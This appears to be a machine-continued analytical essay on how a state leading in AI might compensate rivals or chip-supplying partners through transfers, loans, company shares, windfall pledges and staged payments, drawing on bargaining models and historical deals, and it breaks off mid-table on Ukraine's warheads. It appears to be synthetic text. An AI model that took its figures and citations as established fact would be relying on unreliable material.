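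A transfer of $340 billion a year would equal more than a third of Taiwan's annual output of roughly $900 billion, but less than 2% of China's. A leader could therefore make a chip-making ally a very attractive offer out of its present wealth. It couldn't come close to offering the nine years of the pie that an equal rival would require if the pie included the rival's whole economy.

### Why having the money isn't enough

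A US president can't send $340 billion abroad without approval from Congress. In October 2023, the Biden administration asked for about $61 billion for Ukraine, a friendly country at war, and Congress took six months to approve it. A payment to China on a similar scale, in return for slowing its AI programme, would face far stronger opposition. The Marshall Plan passed in April 1948, weeks after a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia had alarmed American legislators, and even then Congress approved the money a year at a time, so Europe needed continued American goodwill to receive the rest.

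Money is also useful to a partner only if it can buy something with it. To give away real wealth, a country must eventually produce more than it uses and send the difference abroad, or give up assets. The United States runs a large trade deficit, so a big transfer would push it to export more, import less or sell more of what it owns. Marshall Plan aid consisted largely of food, fuel and machinery. A partner today might want gas turbines, air defences or AI chips, all of which have long waiting lists. Taiwan is already waiting for more than $20 billion of American weapons it has agreed to buy, and sending it more dollars wouldn't speed up production.

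The recipient must also be able to use what it receives. A sudden inflow of money can drive up a country's wages and currency until its exporters can no longer compete. The French indemnity helped feed a speculative boom in Germany that ended in a crash in 1873. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that technology is often better than money for helping people with unmet basic needs, partly because development aid comes with conditions and distortions. Their moral argument concerns poor countries and applies less to a rich chip exporter, which could put the money in a national investment fund and spend it slowly.

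Saving the money, however, brings back the original problem of depending on the leader's good behaviour. Most of the world's safe assets are bonds and deposits in a few currencies, and the governments that issue those currencies can block access to them. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A partner that keeps a large dollar payment in American banks is exposed to the same risk. It would do better to buy physical assets within its own borders, or gold that it stores itself, even if these earn less.

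### Concessions that have nothing to do with AI

A leader can often give up something that matters little to it but that the partner values highly. These concessions may be the largest early transfers available, because their value doesn't depend on the leader's budget. The precedents come from ordinary diplomacy, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation.

The 2015 nuclear deal eased sanctions on Iran, giving it access to assets held abroad that the US Treasury valued at a little over $50 billion, or more than a tenth of Iran's annual output. The money already belonged to Iran, so it required no comparable payment from American taxpayers. The deal also let Iran sell more oil. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions, which could stop future oil sales but not recover money that Iran had already spent.

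**Tariffs.** Economists who studied the tariffs that the United States imposed on China in 2018 and 2019 found that American buyers bore nearly all of the cost. Cutting a tariff like that saves American buyers money and lets the partner sell more, but the Treasury loses revenue. A later government can also put the tariff back within weeks. Suppose a cut is worth $20 billion a year to a partner, which expects the leader to become dominant after three years. With the same discount factor of 0.95 as before, a permanent cut would be worth $400 billion to the partner. But only the first three years, worth about $57 billion, are an early payment, and the rest is a promise like any other later share.

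**Debt relief.** When Egypt joined the coalition against Iraq in 1990, the United States cancelled nearly $7 billion of its military debt. Since Egypt was struggling to repay, the debt was worth less to the United States than its face value. Cancellation is hard to reverse, because the creditor no longer has a legal claim. Debt relief wouldn't help with a partner like China, which owes the United States almost nothing and holds hundreds of billions of dollars of American government bonds.

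**Existing disputes.** In 1962 the United States secretly agreed to remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey while the Soviet Union withdrew its own from Cuba. The Jupiters were obsolete and the United States was about to replace them with missiles on submarines, so it gave up little of military value. An AI leader might similarly withdraw forces, accept limits on missile defence or recognize a disputed border. It could send forces back later at some expense, but a border it had formally recognized would be harder to dispute again.

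Concessions of this kind can harm a third country. China might well value a change in American policy on Taiwan more than any sum Congress would approve. But Taiwan would then have good reason to demand more in return for its cooperation on chips, or to reconsider cooperating at all. The United States could end up having to compensate Taiwan for what it had conceded to China.

A leader might prefer concessions that it can withdraw if the partner cheats. The partner prefers concessions that are hard to withdraw, so debt relief and released funds are worth more to a suspicious partner than tariff cuts of the same nominal value.

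### What it would cost to match a later share

Suppose the leader promises that once it is dominant it will raise a partner's income tenfold, permanently, and the partner asks for the equivalent today. Each year it would need an extra nine times its present income. A fund that starts paying now must hold nine years' income for the first payment, and enough on top of that to earn nine years' income in interest every year afterwards. At an interest rate r, that takes 9/r. The whole fund, in years of the partner's present income, is

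9 + 9/r = 9(1 + r)/r.

At an interest rate of 5.3%, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95, the fund has to hold about 180 years of income. For Taiwan that is about $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. At 30% the fund has to hold only 39 years of income, or about $35 trillion for Taiwan, which is still more than the United States produces in a year.

The higher rate could arise because people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. If AI also makes new investments very profitable, companies will compete for the money to make them. Suppose people value each proportional rise in income equally, as the two powers do in Forethought's example, and discount next year by 5%. Interest rates would then reach 30% if everyone expected incomes to grow by about 23.5% a year. Government bonds pay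 far less than that now, so investors evidently don't expect such growth soon, or don't expect to share in it.

The timing matters even more than the rate. The leader is unlikely to be able to raise a partner's income tenfold this year. If the extra income would start in ten years, the fund needed today falls to about 107 years of the partner's current income at a rate of 5.3%, or 2.8 years at 30%. For Taiwan, 2.8 years of income is about $2.5 trillion, equal to seven and a half years of payments on the scale of the Marshall Plan.

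A fund sized for a 30% return would be far too small if rates stayed low. At 5.3%, the same 2.8 years of income would grow for ten years and then raise the partner's income by about 24%, instead of the promised 900%. This matters less if AI growth never arrives, because then the leader won't have the gains it promised to share. The partner does badly if the leader grows rich while the partner's fund is invested in ordinary bonds. The partner would therefore want assets whose value rises with AI, most obviously shares in AI companies.

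The partner needn't insist on the full value of the promise, since it doubts that the leader will keep it. If it puts the chance at one in fifty, the promise is worth a fiftieth of the 180-year fund, or 3.6 years of income, to a partner that cares only about the average result, and less to one that dislikes risk. The partner may also expect some of the gains to come through trade. Dennis and colleagues point out that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI's benefits quickly, and that software tends to spread more easily than physical technology. If trade alone would raise the partner's income fourfold, the leader would only have to provide another six times its present income each year, and the fund would shrink by a third. But a dominant leader could cut off that trade, so a cautious partner wouldn't count its full value.

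Many partners want much less than a tenfold rise. A government that fears losing a tenth of its country's income permanently, perhaps because a dominant leader would dictate the terms of trade, could cover the loss with a fund of two years' income at 5.3%, or about five months' income at 30%. Another might mainly want to stay independent. Taiwan planned to spend a little over 3% of its output on defence in 2026, so doubling that budget for ten years would cost about a third of one year's income, or $300 billion. Present wealth could cover that, if the leader can find the weapons. The extra weapons might not be enough to protect the island from a leader with far better AI, so Taiwan would probably ask for more than they cost.

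## Could the leader borrow against wealth it does not yet have, or sell shares in it?

The leader's present wealth falls far short of what an equal rival would require, but a leader on the verge of dominance could borrow against the wealth it expects to gain. It could sell bonds now, give the proceeds to the partner and repay the bondholders once it is rich. It could also give the partner shares in its AI companies, or sell shares to raise the money. If the partner receives cash, it no longer has to wait for the gains, because the investors wait instead.

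### How borrowing could buy off a rival

Krainin and colleagues, whose model gave the rival's price, describe the rising state as short of cash rather than insolvent. It can't credibly promise its future gains to its rival, but it may be able to borrow against them and give the rival the money.

Suppose the leader sells a bond that promises to repay B next year. Lenders could earn a safe interest rate r elsewhere, and they expect the leader to default with probability δ, in which case they get nothing. They will therefore pay q for each unit of debt, where

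q = (1 − δ)/(1 + r).

At a safe interest rate of 6%, a promise to repay $1 in a year raises 94 cents today if repayment is certain, and 47 cents if the chance of repayment is 50%.

The leader gives the partner the whole of this year's pie and borrows the rest. If its chance of winning a war is s today and will rise to s′ with probability ρ, the smallest loan that prevents war is

qB = βρ(s′ − s)/(1 − β) − s − (1 + β)κ.

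The first term is what the partner expects to lose from the shift in power. The second is the leader's share of this year's pie, which the partner now also gets. The third is the cost of war that the partner avoids, plus the small amount it can still extract next year.

If the two sides are equal and the leader is certain to become dominant, with β at 0.95 and κ at 0.5 as before, the loan has to be 9.5 − 0.5 − 0.975, or about 8.0 years of the pie. This is the earlier price of 9.0 minus the roughly one year that the leader can pay from its own resources. At 6% interest, the leader will owe about 8.5 next year.

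Lenders won't lend more than the leader could repay. Once dominant, the leader could insist on keeping all later pies except half a year's worth, which it would give up to avoid a war. Its share would be worth 19.5 years of pie when valued next year, or 18.5 when discounted to the present, as Krainin and colleagues do. The debt is less than half of that, so the leader could repay it.

The leader must also prefer borrowing to fighting today. War is worth 9.5 years' pie to it. If it borrows, it gets nothing this year and keeps 11.0 next year after repaying the debt. That is worth 10.4 now, so it borrows. Avoiding the war saves the two sides one year's pie in total. The partner receives only what it could have won by fighting, so the leader keeps the saving and can spend it on interest. At a safe rate above about 18%, the interest would cost more than the war, and the leader would stop borrowing.

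The table applies the same steps to other cases at 6%. The last row goes beyond the paper by assuming that if the technology succeeds, every later pie is ten times as large, whoever holds it.

| Leader's chance of winning a war | Loan needed | Debt due next year | Most it could repay if the shift happens | Most it could repay if it doesn't | Highest safe rate it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
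| 50%, certain to reach 100% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 18.5 | – | 18% |
| 50%, even odds of reaching 100% | 3.3 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 9.0 | 37% |
| 20%, certain to reach 60% | 6.4 | 6.8 | 10.9 | – | 22% |
| 20%, even odds of reaching 100% | 6.4 | 13.6 | 18.5 | 3.3 | 22% |
| 50%, even odds of reaching 100%, later pies tenfold if it does | 46 | 98 | 190 | 9.0 | 8% |

All five cases would end in war without a loan, but in each one the leader can find a lender and would rather borrow than fight. Under these assumptions, borrowing solves most of the problem that the leader's present wealth can't solve.

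### Uncertain dominance and expensive credit

Krainin and colleagues find that some shifts still cause war, and that for a given average size, unlikely but extreme shifts are the most dangerous. The third and fourth rows of the table show why. In both, the leader's chance of winning rises by 40 points on average, so the partner asks for the same loan. But the leader in the fourth row can't repay if the shift doesn't happen, so lenders demand twice as much when it does. Krainin and colleagues suggest that a nuclear weapons programme is therefore harder to finance peacefully than a purchase of conventional arms. The peer-reviewed version, *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (Krainin, Ramsay and colleagues, 2022), keeps this as a main result.

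In the working paper, though, the result depends on comparing a debt due next year with a repayment limit discounted back to this year. If both are in next year's terms, lenders refuse only when the debt would take everything a dominant leader could pay. A leader facing a debt that large would already have preferred to fight, so the lenders' limit never affects the outcome. Unlikely shifts would then be harder to finance only for reasons outside the model, such as lenders' dislike of risk. Real lenders do dislike risk, particularly with very large sums.

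AI might not make the leader dominant, but if it did, the shift in power would be about as extreme as a shift can be. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a first superintelligence project that might automate nearly the whole economy and disarm every other military power without bloodshed, though it calls this speculative. In the second row, a leader that starts out equal and fails to become dominant could still repay its debt. The last row is closer to what people expect of AI. There, the partner gives up a claim on a much bigger pie, so the loan grows to 46 years of today's pie, and lenders lose everything if the technology disappoints.

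Higher interest rates also make war more likely in the model by making loans more expensive. Krainin and colleagues add that a war in one region could raise rates and so make war more likely in others. In the last row, the leader gives up at 8%, because avoiding war still saves only one year of today's pie while the interest is due on 46. It would accept a higher rate if a war over the bigger pie also did more damage.

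Very fast growth could produce interest rates of 30%, but these would do less harm than the table implies, because a leader that expected to be far richer would care less about money due later. In the model, the leader loses from borrowing only to the extent that lenders charge more than the rate at which it discounts future money.

### Who would lend, and would the leader repay?

Lenders can lend only what exists now. If the contested pie were worth $1 trillion a year, the leader in the first row would need to borrow about $8 trillion, which is more than four years of US federal borrowing at the 2025 rate. If the pie were the whole Chinese economy, the loan would exceed a year of world output.

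Krainin and colleagues assume that the money comes from lenders outside the conflict, whom no state involved could attack. The partner can't be the lender, they explain, because a debt to the partner is just another promise to pay it later, and a leader that would break one promise would break the other. Their theorem about networks of states also implies that loans from third countries that might be drawn into the war can't always prevent it. Most of the world's savers are outsiders to a dispute over a province, but a leader that could disarm every other power could reach almost any foreign lender. A Gulf state's investment fund that bought the leader's bonds today would be no more able than the partner to make a dominant leader pay.

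The model also assumes that the leader defaults only if it can't pay. Krainin and colleagues call this a stark simplification, but they justify it by arguing that a state that defaults loses access to later loans, which it may need to survive the next shift in power. That reasoning is weaker for a dominant leader, which would have little use for later loans and no rival left to pay off.

The history of war finance supports the doubt that a dominant leader would repay. In *Borrowed Power*, Slantchev (2010) reviews several centuries of it and finds that governments usually tried hard to repay, because each expected another war and lenders judged it on its record. Louis XIV's ministers repudiated debts more than once, and he then had to pay higher rates to finance his next wars. Outright repudiation mostly followed catastrophes such as defeat. A dominant leader could easily repay, but it would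 no longer have the prospect of another war as a reason to.

The leader's own citizens are better placed to make it repay its debts. They vote, they can sue in its courts, and its banks and pension funds would fail if it defaulted on its bonds. An American government could therefore borrow from American savers and send the money abroad, so that the partner doesn't have to trust Washington to pay it later. Krainin and colleagues cite a long-standing argument among political scientists that constitutional limits on rulers make a state's debt more credible, though the evidence is mixed. They think this might help explain why the United States overtook Britain peacefully.

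Domestic borrowing would draw on the same present wealth as a tax, some of which now pays for data centres. It would spare the government an unpopular tax today, but taxpayers would still have to repay the debt if dominance never came. Savers who bought the bonds would also risk losing money if the payment failed to keep the peace. Research reported by Columbia Business School, covering more than three centuries of American and British government debt, found that bondholders lost about 14% in real terms, on average, over the first four years of a war.

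A leader that can borrow to pay a partner can also borrow to pull further ahead. In Slantchev's model, states borrow to buy arms. A government has to repay its debts if there is peace but often repudiates them if it loses a war, so heavy borrowing makes peace more expensive for it. It may then need larger concessions than its opponent will grant, and the two can end up fighting even though neither is hiding anything. A partner that saw the leader's debts rising would want proof that the leader was using the money to pay it and not to build more data centres.

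### What investors already pay for future AI wealth

A share, unlike a bond, doesn't promise a fixed sum. Its value rises if AI succeeds, and if AI disappoints, the company owes its shareholders nothing, so the leader can't be left with a debt it is unable to pay.

Such shares now have a public price. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. This valued the company at $1.5 trillion counting staff options and similar claims, and at $1.1 trillion without them, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The shares closed at $126 on 4 December. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), from a German investor website, puts the company's value that day at $1.66 trillion, which matches the narrower count. The wider count would give about $2.3 trillion. OpenAI is still private. Its latest target valuation was $1.25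 trillion, down from an earlier figure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

These prices are high for companies that lose money, but small compared with the wealth that dominance might bring. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and expect Anthropic to make no profit for five years. To justify $1.66 trillion, it would then have to earn about $270 billion a year indefinitely, roughly what NVIDIA earns now. If investors were sure that it would earn as much as the whole American economy produces today, $31 trillion a year, it would be worth about $190 trillion by the same calculation, more than a hundred times its current price.

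So on this arithmetic the price allows for less than a 1% chance of that outcome, even if investors expected nothing else from the company. Investors may think the outcome is very unlikely. They may also doubt that the government of such a company's country would let ordinary shareholders keep the profits, in which case the price already includes a discount for the same broken promise that the partner fears. Or they may care less about money in a world where nearly everyone is rich. Any of these would lower the price, so it is weak evidence about the odds of dominance.

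Selling shares at that price would raise only what today's investors think the future is worth. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from its public sale and a private one alongside it, the largest such offering ever, but the company has its own commitments to meet with that money. A government would have to own the shares before it could use the proceeds to pay a partner.

The leader could give the partner shares directly instead of selling them. A tenth of Anthropic, OpenAI and NVIDIA together would be worth about $650 billion, using NVIDIA's November value of $3.6 trillion from The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is nearly three-quarters of Taiwan's annual output and about 3% of China's. The government would have to buy the shares from their current owners or persuade the companies to issue new ones, which would dilute existing shareholders' stakes.

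### Selling the shares or keeping them

A partner that sells its shares immediately gets cash, and the buyer takes on the risk that the leader will take the shares away. The natural buyers are American investors, who have the most reason to trust American courts. The sale is fully an early transfer, but the share price may fall. CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, fell to around $73 within days and then recovered to a record. A partner trying to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth quickly, while investors were worried about a confrontation between states, would probably get much less than the quoted price.

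A partner that receives shares early but keeps them through the leader's rise to dominance still depends on receiving its gains later. The leader could tax the profits, freeze the shares, force foreigners to sell or take over the company. It could also leave the shareholders alone and move the valuable work out of the company, for example by building its most powerful systems in a government laboratory. Even an honest leader's gains might not become company profits, because competition could pass them on to customers.

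Still, the possible gain is so large that a partner may want to keep its shares even if it trusts the leader only a little. If a share would be worth a hundred times today's price after dominance, a partner that cares only about the average result should keep the share as long as it sees more than a 1% chance that the leader becomes dominant and then lets it collect. A government that needs the money now to defend itself can't wait, however good the odds. It might sell most of its stake, spend the proceeds on its own security and keep the rest.

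### Bostrom's proposal for open ownership

The most detailed case for letting foreigners own part of the leader is *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). It proposes that one or more companies build AGI under their home government's rules while people and states around the world buy their shares. Bostrom thinks the current system roughly approximates this. Rival powers could buy shares too, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The shares could come in classes with one, ten or a thousand votes each, and the classes with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

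His investors would get a claim on profits, some say over what the company builds and sells, and several safeguards against seizure. The host government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares, ideally in laws and treaties. The company would place some of its data centres in other countries, and those countries could seize them as a last resort if the host government broke these promises.

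Foreign shareholders are better protected if American politicians, pension funds and wealthy families hold the same shares, because an attack on the company's property rights then threatens those Americans' wealth too. Unlike a treaty, shared ownership gives the partner a group of powerful people inside the leader with money at stake. The protection weakens if the government can single out foreign owners, as Western governments did when they froze Russia's reserves. American regulators can already block foreign investments in sensitive companies, cap them or strip them of voting rights, as Bostrom notes.

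He thinks owning shares might make rivals hurry a little less, and that it could tip the balance if racing became obviously dangerous to everyone, but he doesn't claim it would end the race. Rivals might build their own systems even if they owned large stakes in the leader's companies and trusted its promises, because the leader could still refuse to sell them its best technology. He also intends the arrangement mainly for the period before full superintelligence and expects governance to need rethinking afterward, but that later period matters most to a partner wondering what happens once the leader is dominant.

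Bostrom's foreign investors pay for their shares, so his proposal transfers nothing to them unless the shares are sold cheaply or given away. Suppliers are already making similar investments. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) lists the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the investors that committed to buy early. TSMC now has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but Taiwan has gained only a claim at the market price, with no compensation for its leverage. The sale also did not offer the influence that Bostrom wants foreign owners to have. *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh) reports that Anthropic's prospectus leaves public investors without control of the company.

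### A pledge to give profits away later

In the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies simply pledge to donate a share of any extremely large profits they later make from AI. They give up nothing today, and because each thinks such profits are unlikely, the pledge seems likely to cost them little.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to an existing model of an AI race. Each firm chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. The more firms dislike losing, the more safety they give up. If losing is half as bad as a disaster and the front-runner leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, the front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

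If both firms pledge half of the prize to causes they mostly like, and consider money going to those causes only 20% as bad as a disaster, winning matters less because the loser also values the donations. The front-runner raises its safety to 0.72, and its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.65, even though it will give away half of the prize. In the paper's main example, two firms would gain by pledging the entire prize as long as they consider the donations no more than 40% as bad as a disaster.

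When Bova and colleagues call the clause highly credible, they mean that firms would rarely want to quit it in the middle of the race. Once the firms learn who is ahead, the front-runner would like a weaker clause but usually still prefers the one it signed to none. The authors' largest concern is whether the winner would pay, and they mention that it might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Their calculations assume that the winner pays. They argue that firms have a strong incentive to find a way to make the promise binding. The leader and its partner have the same incentive, but it hasn't solved their problem.

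The clause also sends the money to good causes, so a partner state would have no particular claim on it and nothing to sell. A leader could change that by issuing the partner a tradable right to part of any windfall. Suppose the right would pay $1 trillion a year, starting ten years from now. An investor who wanted a 10% return and was certain of being paid would give about $3.9 trillion for it today. If the investor put the chance of being paid at one in fifty, the price would be about $77 billion. An American pension fund that trusted its own courts and put the chance at one in five would pay about $770 billion. A partner that doubted the leader would therefore do better to sell the right to the fund.

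## Once paid, what keeps the partner to its side of the deal?

The calculations so far assume that once the leader pays, the partner stops its advanced AI programme or keeps shipping chips. But a rival that has just received several years' worth of the pie has no obvious reason to stop racing. It still has its engineers and data centres, and now has far more money to spend on them. A transfer on the scale of the Marshall Plan, $340 billion a year, would be nearly half of what the four big American technology firms are spending on capital projects in 2026. Export controls might keep the rival from buying the best chips, but it could still build its own chip factories, hire researchers or pay smugglers. Earmarking the money for pensions wouldn't help much, because every dollar the leader supplies for pensions frees a dollar of the rival's own budget.

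The partner faces the risk that the leader will stop paying once it is dominant, and the leader faces the risk that the partner will keep racing once it has the money. Paying early reduces the partner's risk but increases the leader's.

### One payment or several

For illustration, suppose that a rival loses $10 billion each year it keeps its AI programme shut, and that the leader promises it $15 billion a year for five years if it does so. Racing would cost the leader $100 billion in the first year, and this cost would fall by $20 billion a year as the leader pulls ahead, to $20 billion in the fifth. After that the leader is dominant and the rival can't hurt it. If both sides keep the deal, the leader pays $75 billion and avoids $300 billion of losses, while the rival comes out $25 billion ahead.

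If the leader pays the whole $75 billion on the first day, the rival can take the money and keep racing, which leaves it $75 billion ahead instead of $25 billion. If the leader promises to pay the whole sum at the end of the fifth year, the rival has to bear $50 billion of costs and then rely on a dominant leader to pay. Yearly instalments limit how much either side can lose if the other cheats. The leader can lose at most $15 billion if it pays at the start of each year, while the rival can lose at most $10 billion if it is paid at the end of each year.

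### How the five-year deal unravels

Limiting the damage isn't enough to hold the deal together. Suppose the leader pays at the end of each year. By the end of the fifth year it is dominant and would gain nothing from paying the last $15 billion, so it doesn't pay. The rival can foresee this, so it races in the fifth year instead of spending $10 billion on holding back for no reward.

The deal then fails in the fourth year as well. When the fourth payment falls due, the leader knows the rival will race in the fifth year whether or not it is paid, so the leader skips the payment. The rival expects this and races in the fourth year. The same reasoning applies to the third year, then the second, then the first. The rival therefore races from the first day, and the leader loses $300 billion because it couldn't credibly promise to pay $75 billion, which it would gladly have spent.

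If the leader pays at the start of each year, the rival becomes the one who would cheat, but the deal still fails. The rival would take the fifth and last payment and then race, because it has no later payment to lose. The leader therefore withholds that payment, which leaves the rival with no reason to refrain from racing in the fourth year. The same reasoning rules out each earlier payment, back to the first.

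People don't usually reason this ruthlessly. In laboratory versions of such games, many cooperate for most of the game and cheat near the end. But governments employ people to think about the last step, and the stakes in an AI deal would give them good reason to.

### What stops the unravelling

The problem arises because both sides know when the last step will come, so one remedy is to make its timing uncertain. Suppose that at the end of each year the leader finds out whether it has become dominant, and pays only if it hasn't. If the chance of dominance is one in three each year, the rival can expect an average of $10 billion from its $15 billion instalment, which just covers the cost of holding back. If the chance is one in two, the leader would have to raise the instalment to $20 billion. It would be willing to pay that as long as another year of racing would cost it more.

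This works only while the rival is unsure when the leader will become dominant. If it learned that the date was exactly two years away, both sides could reason backwards from it. A forecast that everyone trusted could therefore wreck the deal, even though better information about the other side usually helps arms agreements.

Another remedy is for the partner to have leverage that doesn't shrink. If a year of racing always cost the leader $20 billion, it could never safely stop paying. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, each $15 billion instalment would prevent a loss worth $19 billion. A chip supplier has this kind of leverage until the leader finds another source, and a rival could keep some by leaving its data centres intact but switched off. The leader would have to keep paying for restraint, though, and one that hopes to become dominant may want a more permanent arrangement.

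The remaining remedy is to pay for each piece of leverage as the partner gives it up. Suppose the rival surrenders a fifth of its AI chips each year, and a third party holds that year's payment until inspectors have counted them. Neither side then has to trust the other to continue the deal the next year. If the deal collapses after the third exchange, the rival has given up three-fifths of its chips and been paid for them. The leader also has what it paid for, provided the rival can't quickly replace the chips. A pause in research is harder to sell this way, since the rival could resume right after being paid.

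Paying a rival in stages as it gives up leverage doesn't lower the total payment. In the bargaining model used earlier, each ten-percentage-point cut in an equal rival's chance of stopping the leader costs about two years of the pie, whether the leader buys the cuts all at once or in pieces. The leader also has to price each piece correctly. A rival that sells its first chips weakens its position in every later sale, so it should ask for more than their market price.

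### Schelling's advice to take small steps

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because others can then believe its promises. Nobody would lend to a firm they couldn't take to court. A dominant leader is in roughly the position of such a firm, since no partner could hold it accountable for a broken promise.

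Schelling's main suggestion is to split a promise into small parts. He imagines two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever goes second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to go first. If they divide the million into many small contributions and take turns, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one small contribution at a time. He adds that two parties facing a large issue can negotiate a few minor ones for practice, so that each learns that the other understands the value of being trusted.

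Paying in small steps helps because the temptation to cheat shrinks with the size of the step, while some of the harm from breaking a promise doesn't. This is true even though, on the strict reasoning above, small steps should unravel just as large ones do, because there is still a last one. Suppose that breaking its word would cost the dominant leader $1 billion in embarrassment and lost trade, a trivial sum for such a state. It would skip a single payment of $75 billion or a last yearly payment of $15 billion. But if it pays weekly, the last payment is about $290 million, and the leader is better off paying it. Since the rival can rely on the last payment, it has a reason to hold back in the week before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week.

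Weekly payments require weekly checking, but restraint in AI research is hard to see. Schelling notes that bargainers often have to settle on something observable instead of what they care about, as when an employer pays a salesman by sales because it can't measure effort. An AI deal might count chips or measure the electricity a data centre draws. Both are imperfect because a rival could do a lot of useful research on computers that the inspectors never find. Schelling also mentions a blunter approach, in which two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless.

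Punishment for cheating also works better in small steps. A threat to end all aid over one violation is hard to believe because ending it hurts both sides, but a small cut for each small violation is easy to carry out. The partner has to be able to see the cuts, though. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. According to Schelling, the plan was unconvincing because the agency had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. An AI leader would therefore need to publish its payment schedule before the first payment.

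### Ray's theorem on who should wait

Moving in small steps does not settle how the two sides should spread their gains over the life of the deal. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) answers this for a relationship in which only one side can break its word. A principal and an agent make a new agreement in every period. The principal may refuse to deal at the start of a period but always keeps its agreement for that period. The agent can take what the principal provides and then renege.

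Ray calls a series of agreements self-enforcing if, in every period, the agent expects at least as much from continuing as from reneging, and the principal expects at least as much as it could get by walking away. The series is efficient if no other self-enforcing series would give one party more without giving the other less. He proves that every efficient series, after a finite number of periods, settles into the terms that give the agent the most of any efficient series. The principal's initial bargaining strength affects only how long this takes.

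One of Ray's examples is an employer and a worker who might shirk. To put numbers on it, suppose that producing h units of output costs the worker h²/200 in effort, that each side values next period at 40% of this one, and that a worker who shirks loses the job and gets nothing afterwards. The best output would be 100 units, at an effort cost of 50. But even if the worker received every later gain from the job, those gains would be worth only 33 today, less than the 50 saved by shirking. The employer can count on at most 80 units. The table shows the best series of agreements the employer could get.

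| Period | Output | Wage | Cost of effort | Employer's profit | Worker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 13 | 13 | 38 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 32 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 and after | 80 | 80 | 32 | 0 | 48 |

The employer takes all the gains in the first two periods and none afterwards, because a gain that the worker expects in the third period also discourages shirking in the first and second. The same gain in the first period would benefit the worker but would not discourage shirking. So an employer that wants a larger total share does best to take it at the start and let the worker's rewards accumulate later.

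Ray doesn't discuss AI or rival states, so this extends his result beyond the cases he had in mind. If the leader is the party that can renege, it takes the worker's place and the partner takes the employer's. The partner should then collect its gains first and the leader later, so that the prospect of future gains gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. This is a second argument for paying early, because it suggests that even an arrangement both sides could trust would work better if the partner received its share first.

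In Ray's model, the agent's gain from reneging depends on the current agreement but doesn't grow from year to year. This is an important mismatch, because an AI leader can seize more as it pulls ahead. Once the leader's gain from reneging exceeds anything the partner could still offer, no later terms are self-enforcing, and the partner should expect nothing more from the leader. The theorem also holds only where the temptation to renege limits the deal. If both sides cared enough about the future for any reasonable promise to be safe, they could divide the gains evenly over time and would have no reason to pay the partner first.

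The best time to pay can also depend on which side is more impatient. Ray cites work by Lehrer and Pauzner showing that when two parties discount the future differently, an efficient deal rewards the more patient one later. This is one more reason to pay the partner early if its government mainly worries about its next election. But it is a reason against paying the partner first if the leader is more impatient, perhaps because its legislators face voters every two years.

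The partner's power to renege, which Ray's main model leaves out, matters most. He conjectures that when several parties can break their word, the terms eventually become efficient among those parties alone, and he suggests that the terms gradually shift in favour of whoever finds it easiest not to comply. A partner that gets its share early has no reason to comply later, so its rewards should come late, as the leader's should, but they can't both come last.

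The leader can decide whether to pay all at once or gradually based on how easily the partner can reverse what it has done. A partner that destroys a factory or ships its weapons abroad can't easily renege, so the leader can safely pay it at once. But a partner that has only agreed not to train large models can renege at any time, so the leader should pay for that restraint gradually, as it happens.

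Ray also points out that a principal with many possible agents could dismiss each one just as the terms turned in that agent's favour, then start again with another. A chip-making state with two would-be leaders competing for its help might similarly take one's early payments and then sign with the other. Ray thinks this is less of a problem if later agents can see how the principal treated earlier ones, or if switching is expensive. Both might well be true of a deal between governments over chips.

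### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on Ukrainian soil. Russia and the United States wanted the warheads moved to Russia, and Ukraine wanted something in return. *The Trilateral Process* (Brookings, 2011), a detailed history by Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, describes the order in which the two sides delivered.

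| Date | What Ukraine gave up | What Ukraine received |
|---|---|---|
| By May 1992 | Its tactical (short-range) warheads | The right to watch Russia dismantle them, but no payment |
| January 1994 | A promise to send Russia every strategic (long-range) warhead | Promises of nuclear fuel, at least $175 million in American aid and security assurances |
| From March 1994 | Strategic warheads on a monthly schedule, 60 in the first month | Fuel rods for its power stations, arriving from April on a matching schedule |
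| December 1994 | Any claim to be a nuclear state, by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain |
| May 1996 | The last strategic warheads | A settlement with Russia over how much debt it would cancel |

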